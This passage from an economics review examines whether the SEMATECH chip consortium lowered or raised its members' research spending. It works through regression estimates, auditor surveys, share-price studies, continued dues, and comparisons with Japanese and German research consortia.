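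With enough data, this method gives the right answer, provided the instruments are unconnected with the accidents. But it discards much of the information about SEMATECH. The regression uses only yearly changes, so membership matters only when a firm joins or leaves. Irwin and Klenow's data contain eight such changes, since six firms joined in 1988 and two are counted as leaving in 1992. The ordinary regression could use all 32 firm-years of membership. It is also hard to detect an immediate effect in 1988, because SEMATECH didn't open its factory until November.

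### The new estimates

Flamm and Wang extended the data to 1998 and added 46 firms. The table shows how the estimated first-year effect changes with the sample and the method. Standard errors are in parentheses. Chance alone is unlikely to produce an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero.

| Firms and final year | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, differenced, with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
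| All 71 original firms, 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) | not given |
| Broad, 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.35 (1.08) | −1.21 (1.81) |
| Broad and narrow, 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.54) | −0.13 (1.07) |
| Broad, narrow and fabless, 1993 | +0.07 (0.80) | −1.20 (0.51) | not given |
| Broad, 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) | −1.13 (1.58) |
| Broad and narrow, 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) | −0.71 (1.23) |
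| Broad, narrow and fabless, 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) | −1.02 (2.60) |

The weighted estimates are the best evidence that members spent less. All seven are negative, and six are more than two standard errors from zero. But they all rely on the same few members, so they are not independent findings.

The unweighted estimates don't support the finding. They range from −6.53 to +1.24 points, and none is clearly different from zero. Among broad producers up to 1998, the estimated effect is +1.24 points without weights and −2.28 with them, with the same firms, years and equation. A reader who saw only the unweighted figure would probably conclude that SEMATECH had raised its members' research spending.

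After differencing, the weighted estimates are still negative but closer to zero and much less certain. For broad and narrow producers up to 1993, the estimated effect shrinks from −1.52 to −0.13. Weighting by assets adjusted for inflation, as Irwin and Klenow did, gives +0.05. The differenced results are too imprecise to confirm or contradict a cut of 1.5 points.

Flamm and Wang also calculated robust standard errors, which allow the amount of random variation to differ between observations. This changes some of the details. For example, the differenced estimate of −1.13 for broad producers up to 1998 has a robust standard error of only 0.58, which brings it close to statistical significance. But robust standard errors can be misleadingly small when an estimate depends on a handful of firms joining or leaving.

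The unweighted standard errors grew sharply in the extended data, although more data normally makes estimates more precise. For broad and narrow producers, the regression's typical error rose from 2.7 points in the original data to 23.6 points in the extended data, and it reached 40.8 points with fabless firms included. Young companies with very low sales are probably part of the reason. A start-up with sales of $1 million and research of $3 million has an R&D intensity of 300%, and if its sales rise to $3 million the next year, the figure drops to 100%. A few such firms can affect the unweighted results far more than any change at Intel. They affect the weighted results less because they have few assets.

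The extended sample adds only one SEMATECH member, the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics, which joined in 1998. It still lacks IBM, Motorola and six other founders, whose absence was the main gap in the original sample. The new non-members include Mitsubishi Electric, a Japanese conglomerate that also makes lifts and power equipment. A firm of that size could heavily influence a comparison weighted by assets.

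### How large a fall is plausible

In the original data, the weighted results imply that members' R&D intensity eventually fell by about 2 points. This is more than the 1.4 points on which the $300 million figure is based, because Flamm and Wang let the effect build up over time. In the extended data, the long-run effect is −4.6 points for broad and narrow producers together and −8.7 points for broad producers alone.

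The largest of these estimates, a long-run cut of 8.7 percentage points, is hard to believe. It would mean that without SEMATECH, members would have spent about 20% of their sales on research from 1988. They actually spent 11.4%, and had spent 10.5% before SEMATECH.

Even the smaller estimates look high compared with the research that SEMATECH could replace. By Webre's figures, manufacturing took 10 to 15% of chipmakers' research money, which is 1.2 to 1.8% of sales for a firm that spends 12% of its sales on research. A fall of 1.4 percentage points would equal most of even the higher figure, and a fall of 2 points would exceed it. A SEMATECH official told Flamm and Wang in 2001 that members' accounts counted dues as research spending, so members' own research must have fallen by even more than the total.

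Members might have planned to spend more on manufacturing research if SEMATECH had not existed, and some may have spent more than the average to begin with. Otherwise, part of the measured fall must have had another cause.

### Changes over time

SEMATECH changed its programme several times, so Flamm and Wang also let its effect vary by period. They used statistical tests to choose periods within which the effect seemed roughly constant. These are the results for broad and narrow producers:

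| Period | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, differenced, with instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | +0.65 (11.4) | −2.08 (1.82) | −0.46 (1.53) |
| 1989–92 | −8.49 (6.49) | −2.29 (0.97) | −1.40 (1.32) |
| 1993–97 | +0.13 (7.25) | −1.57 (0.72) | −0.97 (1.30) |
| 1998 | −2.18 (15.0) | −5.51 (0.94) | −5.10 (1.48) |

If sharing results caused the fall in spending, the effect should have been small in 1988 and larger as the research came in. The differenced results fit that pattern, but the ordinary weighted results show almost as large a fall in 1988 as in the next four years. The effect also seems smaller after 1992, which would make sense because more of the budget then went to equipment research that members had mostly not been doing themselves. But all of these differences are well within the margin of error.

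In 1998, by contrast, members' R&D intensity was more than 5 points lower than the equation predicts for non-members in both weighted versions. Flamm and Wang write that none of the differenced estimates is statistically significant, but the 1998 estimate is more than three standard errors from zero.

The chip industry's research spending rose sharply as a share of sales in 1998. Flamm and Wang speculate that SEMATECH's members had already invested in faster technology and could "hang back" while other firms spent heavily to catch up. The foreign firms that joined that year may also have brought in money that reduced the American members' costs.

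SEMATECH is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. At the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, 5.5 points would be $1.1 billion, about seven times the consortium's yearly budget in the late 1990s. The downturn in the chip market is a simpler explanation, if it hit non-members' sales harder than members'. STMicroelectronics' arrival in the members' group also complicates the comparison. The 1998 result shows how easily a large gap can appear in the equation as an effect of SEMATECH when something else may have caused it.

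### Equipment suppliers

Flamm and Wang used a separate sample of equipment and materials companies to test whether SEMATECH raised its suppliers' research spending. Companies that wanted to cooperate with the consortium could join an associated body called SEMI/SEMATECH, and their regression compares firms that joined with firms that didn't.

The estimated effect on suppliers' R&D intensity is +0.44 points without weights (standard error 2.29) and +1.07 points with them (standard error 1.30). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and the 95% interval for the weighted one runs from about −1.5 to +3.6. With differencing and instruments, the weighted estimate becomes −2.17 (standard error 3.64).

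The positive estimates agree with what suppliers told GAO about expanding their research, but they add little to that testimony because the sample is poorly suited to the question. It is drawn from an industry code that Flamm and Wang call a grab-bag, and it includes a company named Hi-Rise Recycling Systems. It also lists GCA, the stepper maker that SEMATECH had tried to rescue, as a non-member.

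### What Flamm and Wang concluded

Flamm and Wang thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, "to the extent that these exercises can be believed". They had hoped to get clearer results by correcting the errors and adding data, but the standard errors stayed large and the estimates shifted whenever they changed which firms, years or method they used.

Flamm and Wang blamed the equation. It assumes that without SEMATECH, each firm's R&D intensity would have stayed a fixed distance from an industry-wide level, apart from the carry-over from the year before. A chipmaker that moved from memory chips to microprocessors would break that assumption. The estimates of b, the carry-over, also cast doubt on the equation. If it described chipmakers well, b should be similar in every sample. In the extended data, before differencing, b ranges from −0.04, which would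 mean that last year's R&D intensity has almost no effect on this year's, to 0.74.

These faults also limit what Flamm and Wang can show. They corrected the statistical bias from last year's spending, but not the possible bias from firms choosing whether to join. Their unstable results are a strong reason to distrust any precise figure, but don't show that the true effect was zero.

Flamm and Wang also did not think that lower spending could settle what kind of research SEMATECH funded or whether it deserved its subsidy. In their view, a fall in spending shows only that the savings from sharing research outweighed the effect of coordinating it, while an increase would have shown the opposite.

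### Later studies

Irwin and Klenow don't seem to have published a reply, and nobody appears to have rerun the spending regressions as of late 2026. The economics database IDEAS lists works citing Irwin and Klenow's original working paper, the latest from 2025. None has a title that suggests a response to Flamm and Wang or a new estimate of SEMATECH's effect on members' budgets. Flamm studied SEMATECH again in 2009, but looked at its effect on the pace of chip technology.

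Later researchers have studied the consortium in other ways. Song (2006), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Cooperative Research in the Semiconductor Industry*, built a model of chipmakers that compete to sell products but may cooperate on general manufacturing technology. The study, which became a journal article in 2011, first uses data on individual products to estimate how buyers respond to price and quality. It then calculates how much firms would spend on research if they cooperated and how much they would spend if each invested alone.

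In Song's model, cooperating firms spend four-fifths less than they would in competition. This cut is much larger than the fall of about an eighth in Irwin and Klenow's study, but the model covers only manufacturing research. If that research costs a competing firm 1.2 to 1.8% of its sales, the cut would save about 1.0 to 1.4% of sales, which is close to the original estimate. The agreement is suggestive at most, because Song calculated the cut from assumptions about how firms behave and did not observe it in their accounts, and because SEMATECH's members kept doing manufacturing research of their own.

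Song's model also shows why research spending is a poor measure of the benefit to society. Cooperating firms introduce better products less often, which hurts buyers. But competing firms sometimes charge more for products of the same quality, and in the model these higher prices usually hurt buyers more than the slower improvement does. Cooperation is therefore more likely to leave buyers better off, even though research spending falls by 80%.

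In *Between Promise and Performance*, Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner (2019) studied technical performance instead of spending. They used data on semiconductor firms from 1986 to 2001 to test whether SEMATECH improved its members' positions in the industry's network of research alliances, and whether better-placed firms made chips with finer circuit lines. Line width reflects what a firm knows more directly than its research budget does. But a member could reach finer lines while spending more or less on research, so this approach can't settle the dispute over budgets. Settling it would require the research accounts of the eight founding members that both sets of regressions left out, with spending on chips separated from spending on computers, telephones and other products.

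## Surveys, project returns, share prices and continued dues: was SEMATECH worth it to members?

The regressions leave out IBM, Motorola and six other founders, but other evidence covers some of them. Several told federal auditors what they had gained from SEMATECH, investors revalued some of their shares after its technical announcements, and most kept paying dues after the subsidy ended. This evidence mainly concerns whether membership was worth its price, and it could have been worth it to a firm that spent either more or less on research as a result.

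### What members told the auditors

For a 1991 survey, GAO interviewed executives from only seven of SEMATECH's 14 members, choosing them partly for variety and partly because they were available. Executives from all seven said SEMATECH's research had improved their companies' operations. Four companies had adopted its methods for evaluating and improving equipment, for example, and two had used its factory designs to build their own factories. Irwin and Klenow cite the survey as showing that most members were generally satisfied.

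These executives sat on the technical board that helped set SEMATECH's research priorities, so they were partly judging their own work. Most projects were not due to finish until late 1991 or 1992, and the executives thought it too soon to judge the effect on the industry. One of the seven came from LSI Logic, which announced in January 1992 that it was leaving SEMATECH.

In 1992, GAO asked all the founding members how they rated their overall return on investment. Thirteen replied in writing:

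| Answer | Members |
|---|---|
| Breaking even or better overall | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
| Broke even or better for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Lower returns than expected | Harris, LSI Logic |
| Examples of benefits, but no overall answer | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |
| No reply | Micron Technology |

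NCR said SEMATECH had helped it introduce new technology 9 to 12 months sooner. Advanced Micro Devices expected at least a twofold return on its future dues. These were the companies' own judgements, and one member pointed out that some benefits, such as better relations with suppliers, were hard to quantify. The same questionnaire included a question about why federal funding should continue, which gave members a reason to sound positive.

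Breaking even on subsidised dues also doesn't show that SEMATECH was worth its full cost. Members paid about $100 million a year towards a $200 million budget. If every member had gained exactly $1 for each $1 it paid, equipment makers, chip buyers and other outsiders would have had to gain another $100 million a year for total gains to match the budget. If every member had doubled its money, as Advanced Micro Devices expected to, members' gains alone would have covered the whole budget.

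In September 1992, GAO concluded that SEMATECH had shown that a consortium could help improve an industry's technological position while protecting the government's interest in sound management. Reason contrasted this conclusion with Klenow's view that the consortium was not worth the public money. Both can be right, because a consortium can improve technology and still cost more than the improvement is worth. GAO did not calculate a return on the federal contribution. It was also unsure whether other industries could repeat SEMATECH's success, or whether that success would create many American jobs, since several members were building factories abroad.

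### The poll on research spending

Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members whether taking part had raised, lowered or had no effect on their total research spending, including dues. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect, meaning the dues came out of an unchanged research budget. The other two said SEMATECH had made their research more efficient and so allowed them to spend less.

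The three firms with unchanged budgets must have cut their own research by as much as they paid in dues. This fits what AT&T and Texas Instruments told GAO, that any increase in dues would have to come out of their other research. The lower spending at two firms supports the sharing hypothesis. So does the account of William Spencer, SEMATECH's second chief executive, who recalled in a National Academies publication that companies had been working separately on the same problems and saved a great deal of time and money by solving them together.

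None of the five firms that replied reported spending more. Firms chose whether to reply, and Irwin and Klenow warn that this may have biased the results. If the five had been picked at random, their answers would be good evidence against a widespread increase. Had seven of the 14 members raised their spending, the chance of picking five that had not would be only about 1%. Had four members raised it, the chance would be about 13%.

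The firms may also have compared their research budgets with what they spent before SEMATECH, rather than with what they would have spent without it. Suppose a company spent 12% of its sales on research both before and after joining, but would have needed to spend 13% to keep up with Japan on its own. It would probably report that SEMATECH had no effect, although membership had saved it 1% of sales.

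### Intel's estimate

The best-known estimate from a member is Intel's. Irwin and Klenow, citing a 1992 account by Burrows, report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for investing about $17 million a year. Some later accounts treat the $17 million as Intel's total investment, which would make the savings 12 to 18 times the cost.

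The yearly figure is much more plausible, because at the maximum dues of $15 million a year, Intel would have paid more than $17 million by its second year. At $17 million a year, it would have invested $68 million over four years or $85 million over five. If the savings cover the same period, they come to between 2.4 and 4.4 times the cost. This is still an excellent return, but it depends on how much Intel's yields would have improved without SEMATECH. American yields were already rising before SEMATECH opened its factory.

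GAO reported that SEMATECH's improvements to one type of machine for depositing tungsten saved more than $2 million a year per machine at full use, according to the consortium's own cost model. A chipmaker running eight of these machines at full use would have saved more than the maximum dues from this project alone. Improvements to a tungsten etching machine saved $180,000 a year per machine.

Intel's estimate and the machine savings both concern production costs. A factory that gets more working chips from each wafer makes more profit, but its owner's research budget need not change. If SEMATECH raised Intel's yields above what Intel could have achieved alone, it also gave Intel knowledge the company would otherwise have lacked. That wouldn't fit a pure version of the sharing hypothesis, in which members save money but learn nothing extra.

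SEMATECH strategist Randy Goodall later claimed an even higher return. He told an international conference that members had earned 540% a year on their investment and gained $2 billion in value over five years, according to *SEMATECH's collaborative model*, in the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor. That gain averages $400 million a year, which at a 540% return implies that members invested roughly $60 million to $75 million a year, well below the consortium's budget of about $160 million in the late 1990s. Either members were paying much less by then, or the two figures don't cover the same spending.

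### Returns on individual projects

An independent evaluation can avoid some of the problems with companies' own estimates, but few economists had attempted one. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, wrote that this was because consortium managers and members expected such an evaluation to be cumbersome and to lack rigour.

Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan published an evaluation of SEMATECH in 1996. According to Flamm and Wang's National Academies study, the three calculated the members' internal rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. This rate is the yearly interest rate at which an investment's later benefits are worth what it cost. For example, a project that costs $10 million now and saves $6 million in each of the next two years has an internal rate of return of about 13%.

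Link, Teece and Finan found that SEMATECH had advanced important technologies "which could not have been justified on economic grounds" without collaboration, as quoted in *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* (Poster, Postek and colleagues, 2022). This supports the commitment hypothesis for those projects, because members had no spending of their own on them to cut.

But a sample of completed projects may contain too many successes. SEMATECH reduced its active projects from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992. If it abandoned some before they were finished, the sample would miss their costs. Suppose a consortium starts ten projects that would each cost 10. It abandons five halfway and finishes five, which are worth 20 each. The finished projects cost 50 and are worth 100, a gain of 100%. Including the abandoned projects raises the cost to 75 and lowers the gain to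 33%.

Choosing only completed projects to study can also understate returns, because it leaves out long projects that pay off later. This was probably a smaller problem at SEMATECH. According to Poster and colleagues, about 80% of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

SEMATECH's overheads were also hard to assign to projects. The consortium tracked outside payments by project, but not internal costs such as salaries. Of the $990 million that SEMATECH spent or budgeted for 1988–92, $371 million was for outside research and project equipment, so each $1 million of these direct costs came with another $1.7 million of general costs. A project with $1 million of direct costs that brought members $2 million would gain 100% on its direct costs but lose about 25% on its full cost of $2.7 million. Members would still gain about 50% on their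 share of the cost, because the government paid half.

Link, Teece and Finan counted only the returns to members. Flamm and Wang note that they did not try to measure SEMATECH's effect on companies' own research spending or its return to society.

### Share prices

Investors' reactions offer evidence that doesn't depend on what members said. In a 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, John Horrigan examined how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. This type of research, called an event study, compares a share's movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. If a company's shares normally follow the market but rise 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the extra 0.5% counts as the effect of the announcement.

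Flamm and Wang report that Horrigan found strong gains for members that made both chips and the systems that used them, such as IBM, Digital Equipment, Rockwell, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T. The announcements had little effect on members that mainly made chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members gained.

Competition may explain this pattern. Suppose a better machine cuts the cost of making a chip from $10 to $9 and every chipmaker can buy it. If they compete closely, the price of the chip also falls by about $1, and the chipmakers earn no more than before. A computer company that uses 10 million chips saves $10 million. If this happened with SEMATECH's improvements, much of the benefit went to chip users, including some outside the consortium.

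Non-members' share-price gains also suggest that the research spilled over. Non-member chipmakers had generally told GAO that they had benefited slightly at most, but they were describing benefits so far, whereas share prices reflect what investors expect in future.

The five system makers whose shares gained are all among the eight founders missing from the spending regressions. The three chipmakers whose shares barely moved are all in the regressions, where members' profits rose by far more than savings on research could explain. If SEMATECH had caused most of that rise, good news about the consortium should have lifted those chipmakers' shares, unless investors already expected it. The share prices are therefore another reason to think that much of the rise in profits had other causes.

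Event studies give only a rough measure of the benefits of a consortium of SEMATECH's size. A benefit of $50 million would raise the value of a $10 billion company by only 0.5%, and shares often move more than that in a day for no clear reason. There is also reason to be cautious about the strong gains of the largest members. For a company worth $50 billion, a 0.5% rise is $250 million, which was more than SEMATECH spent in a year. Other news on the same days could have produced some of these gains.

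### Dues without the subsidy

In the National Research Council volume, Flamm argued that the best test of SEMATECH's worth to its members is whether they would pay for it without a subsidy. Most did, and private contributions were higher after 1996 than before, although some of the money came from new foreign members. Most members had indicated to GAO in 1992 that they would not pay more, but their later payments are better evidence because the subsidy was still at stake when they answered GAO.

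Even as a measure of private value, continued payment of dues sets only a minimum, because a firm that pays $15 million a year may value membership at $16 million or $200 million. The maximum dues were only about 4% of a large member's research budget, and a firm might keep paying that much without strong evidence that it was getting much in return.

Continued payment also reflects only the views of firms that stayed. Three founding members had left, and Irwin and Klenow cite press reports that AT&T gave notice in 1994 that it might leave too. Gordon Moore was disappointed that essentially no new American companies had joined, even though the number of chipmakers had grown rapidly. The firms that paid in the late 1990s were buying a different programme from the one Congress had subsidised in 1988, so their dues are weak evidence that the early spending on the shared factory was worthwhile.

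Firms decide whether to stay in a consortium by comparing membership with being left outside, so they may stay even if they would be better off with no consortium. Suppose each firm would earn 100 if there were no consortium. With a consortium, members earn 95 after dues, while a firm outside earns 90 because it gets new machines later. Every member stays, although all of them would prefer that the consortium not exist. SEMATECH's members were probably not in this position, since they controlled its board and could have closed it.

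Continued dues tell us much less about value to society, because members had no reason to count other people's gains and losses. Ham and colleagues report that early plans for the International 300mm Initiative included a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the prospective members chose something much cheaper. They later paid about $24 million a year and extended the work into 1999, so they evidently thought it worth that price. Meanwhile, suppliers that had followed the timetable were losing money on machines that chipmakers weren't ready to buy. Outsiders can also gain, as when chip users benefit from research they haven't paid for.

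Moore thought the government had also done well. He pointed out that Intel alone was by then paying more tax every quarter than the $850 million the government had contributed to SEMATECH in total. At that rate, Intel's taxes would exceed $3.4 billion a year, and if SEMATECH were responsible for even 5% of them, the government would recover its contribution in about five years. But nobody has established how much of Intel's tax was due to SEMATECH, and Intel owed much of its success to microprocessors, so Moore's comparison shows only that the public return could have been high.

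Members' willingness to pay in 1997 does not prove that the subsidy was unnecessary in 1987. DARPA, which oversaw the government's share, told GAO that federal money had been critical at the start, when many experts doubted that rival chipmakers could cooperate.

### The same return with more research or less

A firm can earn a high private return from a consortium whether its research spending rises or falls. In the table below, four hypothetical firms each pay dues of $5 million and end up $10 million better off. The fourth column shows extra profit before subtracting the cost of research. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

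| Effect of membership | Change in own research | Change in total research spending | Extra profit before research costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces research the firm would have repeated | −15 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Replaces some research and improves yields | −5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Improves yields only | 0 | +5 | 15 | 10 |
| Makes a new chip project worthwhile | +20 | +25 | 35 | 10 |

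The firm in the first row resembles the two in Irwin and Klenow's poll that spent less because their research had become more efficient. The firm in the second row has an unchanged research budget, like the other three that replied. Intel estimated savings like those in the third row, but its estimate doesn't show what happened to its own research. The last row follows Flamm and Wang's argument that shared research can make a member's later projects profitable.

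All four firms could truthfully tell an auditor that they got back three times their dues, and all four would have good reason to keep paying. But the changes in their research budgets would range from a $10 million cut to a $25 million increase. Every firm except the one with the largest cut would know more than it would have without the consortium.

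## What happened to members' spending in other research consortia

Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH's members cut their research spending, but most studies of Japanese consortia and of German firms that did joint research found that participants spent more on research than other firms. However, firms that already do a lot of research are also the most likely to cooperate, and in the best-known Japanese study the increase almost disappears when each firm is compared with its own past. The result closest to SEMATECH's is an estimate for Japanese consortia whose members all came from one industry.

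### Japanese consortia in the 1980s

The Japanese government sponsored at least 237 research consortia between 1959 and 1992, which gives economists much more evidence than a single case would. In *Japanese Research Consortia*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998) studied company data for 1983 to 1989. The firms in their sample took part in 195 projects at one time or another, including 28 in semiconductors and computers and 25 in food and drink.

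Irwin and Klenow recorded only whether a firm belonged to SEMATECH. Many Japanese firms were in several consortia at once, so Branstetter and Sakakibara counted how many each firm belonged to in each year. Their regressions allow for a firm's size and, where they compare different firms, its industry. The result is the percentage by which research spending changes with each additional consortium. Branstetter and Sakakibara's supplementary tables show how much it depends on the method:

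| Method | Change in research spending per extra consortium | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects, size measured by sales | +1.9% | 0.6 |
| Random effects, size measured by capital, with year effects | +1.4% | 0.6 |
| Firm fixed effects, size measured by capital, with year effects | +0.1% | 0.7 |

On the first estimate, a firm in five consortia would spend about 10% more on research than a similar firm in none, but on the last estimate the two firms would spend almost the same amount.

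Random-effects regressions use differences between firms as well as changes within each firm over time. Fixed-effects regressions, like Irwin and Klenow's, use only the changes within each firm. Suppose one firm spends 120 on research every year and always belongs to five consortia, while another of the same size spends 100 and belongs to none. A random-effects regression would attribute part of the gap to the consortia, but a fixed-effects regression would not, because neither firm's spending or membership changed.

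The 95% interval for the fixed-effects estimate runs from about −1.3% to +1.5% per consortium, which excludes the highest of the three estimates. But the fixed-effects estimate may be too low. The number of consortia a firm belonged to barely changed from year to year (the correlation was 0.97), and errors in recording a measure that varies this little can hide a real effect.

Branstetter and Sakakibara report that their findings hold after allowing for the possibility that a firm's research productivity influenced how often it took part. Sakakibara's later review, *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, explains that they used firms' patents in a consortium's field before, during and after the project to separate its effect from strengths the firms already had. This is a good way to study patents, but it doesn't show what a firm would have spent on research without the consortium. The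 fixed-effects estimate is the more direct check on research budgets, and it gives little sign of an increase.

### The mix of members

Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, tested whether the effect on spending depends on who the other members are, which a count of consortia can't show. The sample has 267 Japanese firms, 155 that joined a consortium and 112 that didn't. Sakakibara chose the non-participants from the same industries as the participants and, where several were available, took the one closest in size. The study looks at the first consortium each firm joined, using up to six years of accounts before and after the year of joining. It covers 73 consortia and the years 1969 to 1994.

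Controlling for firm effects, year effects, sales and subsidies, Sakakibara found that joining a consortium raised a firm's research spending by 23% on average. Sakakibara then added an index of how widely the members' main businesses differed, which runs from 0, if they all belong to one industry, to a maximum of 1. The table shows the effect of joining separately from the effects of the mix of members and of an average subsidy.

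| Index of diversity | Joining | Mix of members | Average subsidy | Total change in research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one industry) | −34% | 0 | −11% | −45% |
| 0.5 | −34% | +36% | −11% | −9% |
| 0.8 (average consortium) | −34% | +57% | −11% | +13% |
| 1 (most diverse) | −34% | +72% | −11% | +27% |

Sakakibara reports the total for the average consortium, and the other totals follow from the same coefficients. A consortium with an average subsidy lowers its members' spending if the index is below about 0.62 and raises it otherwise. The regression uses logarithms, so the larger percentages are approximate. A coefficient read as −34%, for example, is actually a fall of 29%.

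The figures for a single industry (an index of 0) are the least certain, because the average consortium had an index of 0.8 and the estimate at 0 depends heavily on assuming that diversity has a linear effect. Sakakibara also tried an index based on how far members' patents fell in different fields. With that index, the average consortium raised spending by 10% and diversity still had a clear positive effect, but the negative effect of joining was no longer statistically significant. In the later journal article, *The Diversity of R&D Consortia and Firm Behavior* (2001), Sakakibara again found that members of more diverse consortia spent more, in a sample of 213 firms.

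Why should different partners lead a firm to spend more? Sakakibara's model relies on absorptive capacity. A firm's usable knowledge is:

own research + (share it can understand × share its partner discloses × partner's research)

A firm's own research increases the share of a partner's results that it can understand, especially if the partner works in an unfamiliar field. Suppose a partner discloses results worth 60. A chipmaker can understand almost everything another chipmaker tells it, so spending 10 more on its own research adds only 10 to its knowledge. If the partner is an optics company, the chipmaker might understand 40% of the results, or 50% if it spends 10 more. The extra spending then adds 16 to its knowledge, of which 6 comes from the partner.

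In this model, a consortium can increase its members' knowledge even when it cuts their research spending. Sakakibara gives a numerical example in which the difference between the partners' knowledge ranges from 0 to 1. The consortium raises research spending only when the difference is above 0.9, but it lowers production costs whenever the difference is above 0.75. Between these two values, members spend less on research than they would alone and still make their products more cheaply.

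Participants' stated motives fit the same pattern. Sakakibara (1997), in *Heterogeneity of Firm Capabilities and Cooperative Research and Development*, analysed 398 questionnaires from participants in Japanese consortia. Sharing costs was a relatively more important motive when members had similar capabilities or the project was large, while learning each other's skills was more important when their capabilities differed. Sakakibara writes that the data also suggest a firm is more likely to raise its research spending when learning skills is the more important motive.

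### Does this explain SEMATECH?

Sakakibara attributes the contrast with SEMATECH to that consortium's membership. SEMATECH brought together chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, so its members would have very little diversity, and they would save more by sharing costs than they would add in spending on learning.

This is plausible, but SEMATECH would not score close to 0 on an index of members' main businesses, because eight of its 14 founders mainly sold something other than chips. The founders were similar in what they brought to the consortium, since all of them made chips and wanted to make them better. An index based on their chip manufacturing would show this similarity, but one based on their main businesses or all their patents could miss it.

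Irwin and Klenow based their estimate on the six founders that mainly sold chips. These firms had the most in common, so if Sakakibara is right, they were also the most likely to save money by sharing costs. An estimate for all 14 founders might therefore have shown a smaller fall in research spending.

SEMATECH's research was also close to the market, and several members sold competing products. Sakakibara argues that firms learn from each other more easily in early research, where their interests conflict less, and that direct competitors have less reason to expand research that would only intensify competition between them. Both arguments imply lower spending in a consortium like SEMATECH. But the Japanese spending studies don't compare early research with research close to the market, so this part of the explanation is untested.

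### Two per cent or thirteen

Sakakibara's estimate for an average consortium is much larger than the 2% or less that Branstetter and Sakakibara found, although both studies use Japanese data and several of the same methods. Sakakibara suggests that a firm's first consortium has the greatest effect, because a firm that has been through several has already learned how to use other firms' research.

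The firm's plans could also explain the difference. According to Sakakibara, established Japanese companies usually entered new businesses by building them internally, and often joined consortia to test the possibilities. A steelmaker that had decided to move into electronics would probably join an electronics consortium and expand its own research at the same time. Its research spending would rise after it joined even if the consortium had no effect. Fixed effects do not remove this problem, and the matched non-participants help only if they were making similar plans. Irwin and Klenow's study has the same weakness.

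Firms can also move money between fields. In a survey that Sakakibara cites, Japanese firms estimated that they spent 38% more in a consortium's field than they would have without it. If that field made up 5% of a firm's research budget and the firm cut nothing else, its total would rise by 1.9%. If the firm took the extra money from other fields, its total wouldn't change. A consortium can therefore greatly increase spending in its field while barely changing its members' total research budgets.

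### German firms that cooperate

European studies mostly cover a wider range of cooperation, including joint projects with customers, suppliers and universities. *An empirical test of models explaining research expenditures and research cooperation* (Kaiser, 2001) used a 1995 survey of German service companies, such as consultancies, transport firms and traders. The spending analysis covers 1,223 firms, all of which spent money on innovation. Kaiser estimated how likely each firm was to cooperate, then used the result to correct the comparison of spending between cooperating and non-cooperating firms.

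Cooperating firms spent 18.3% more on innovation, with a standard error of 14.5 points and a 95% interval of about −10% to +47%. Kaiser describes the effect as weakly significant, with a P-value of 0.10, but that is the value for a one-sided test, which can detect only an increase. A two-sided test gives about 0.21, so the study is weak evidence that cooperation raised spending. Innovation spending also includes the cost of bringing new services to market, so the estimate covers more than research.

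Becker and Dietz, in *R&D Cooperation and Innovation Activities of Firms*, studied 2,048 German manufacturers in 1992, about 37% of which did joint research. They measured each firm's own research spending as a share of its sales, which is closer to Irwin and Klenow's measure. Cooperation raised this share, an effect significant at the 1% level. Firms with more partners also did more research of their own.

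Becker and Dietz found that the influence ran both ways, as firms that did more research were also more likely to cooperate. This can badly distort a simple comparison of members with non-members. Suppose ten firms that would each spend 12% of sales on research join consortia, and ten that each spend 4% stay out. If joining cuts the members' spending to 10%, they still spend 6 points more than the others, so cooperation appears to have raised research spending when it lowered it.

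To separate the two directions of influence, Becker and Dietz estimated them together. As instruments for cooperation, they used obstacles to innovation that firms had reported, such as high costs and a shortage of finance. But a firm that is short of money may well cut its own research whether or not it finds a partner, so the correction is doubtful. Because they had data for only one year, they also could not check how each firm's spending changed after it began to cooperate.

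Results from earlier German studies differ. According to Kaiser, König and colleagues found in 1994 that cooperation raised research intensity, while Inkmann found in 2000 that cooperation had no significant effect, whether with competitors or with customers and suppliers. For Belgium, Becker and Dietz cite a 1997 study by Veugelers, which found that cooperation among manufacturers in Flanders raised research spending only at firms with a full-time research department, as one would expect if firms need their own researchers to learn from partners.

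Becker and Dietz also found that German manufacturers that rated suppliers as an important source of technical knowledge spent a smaller share of their sales on their own research. They interpret this as firms substituting suppliers' knowledge for their own research. If American chipmakers behaved the same way, SEMATECH's turn to equipment makers could have lowered chipmakers' research budgets by improving their suppliers' research, even where the consortium did not duplicate chipmakers' existing work.

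### Separating the subsidy from the cooperation

Many consortia receive public money, so a change in members' spending could come from the subsidy rather than the cooperation. Studies of subsidies to individual firms show the effect a subsidy can have without cooperation. Lach (2000), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, examined grants to Israeli manufacturers in the 1990s. The government usually paid half the cost of an approved project, and the firm repaid the grant through royalties if the project succeeded commercially.

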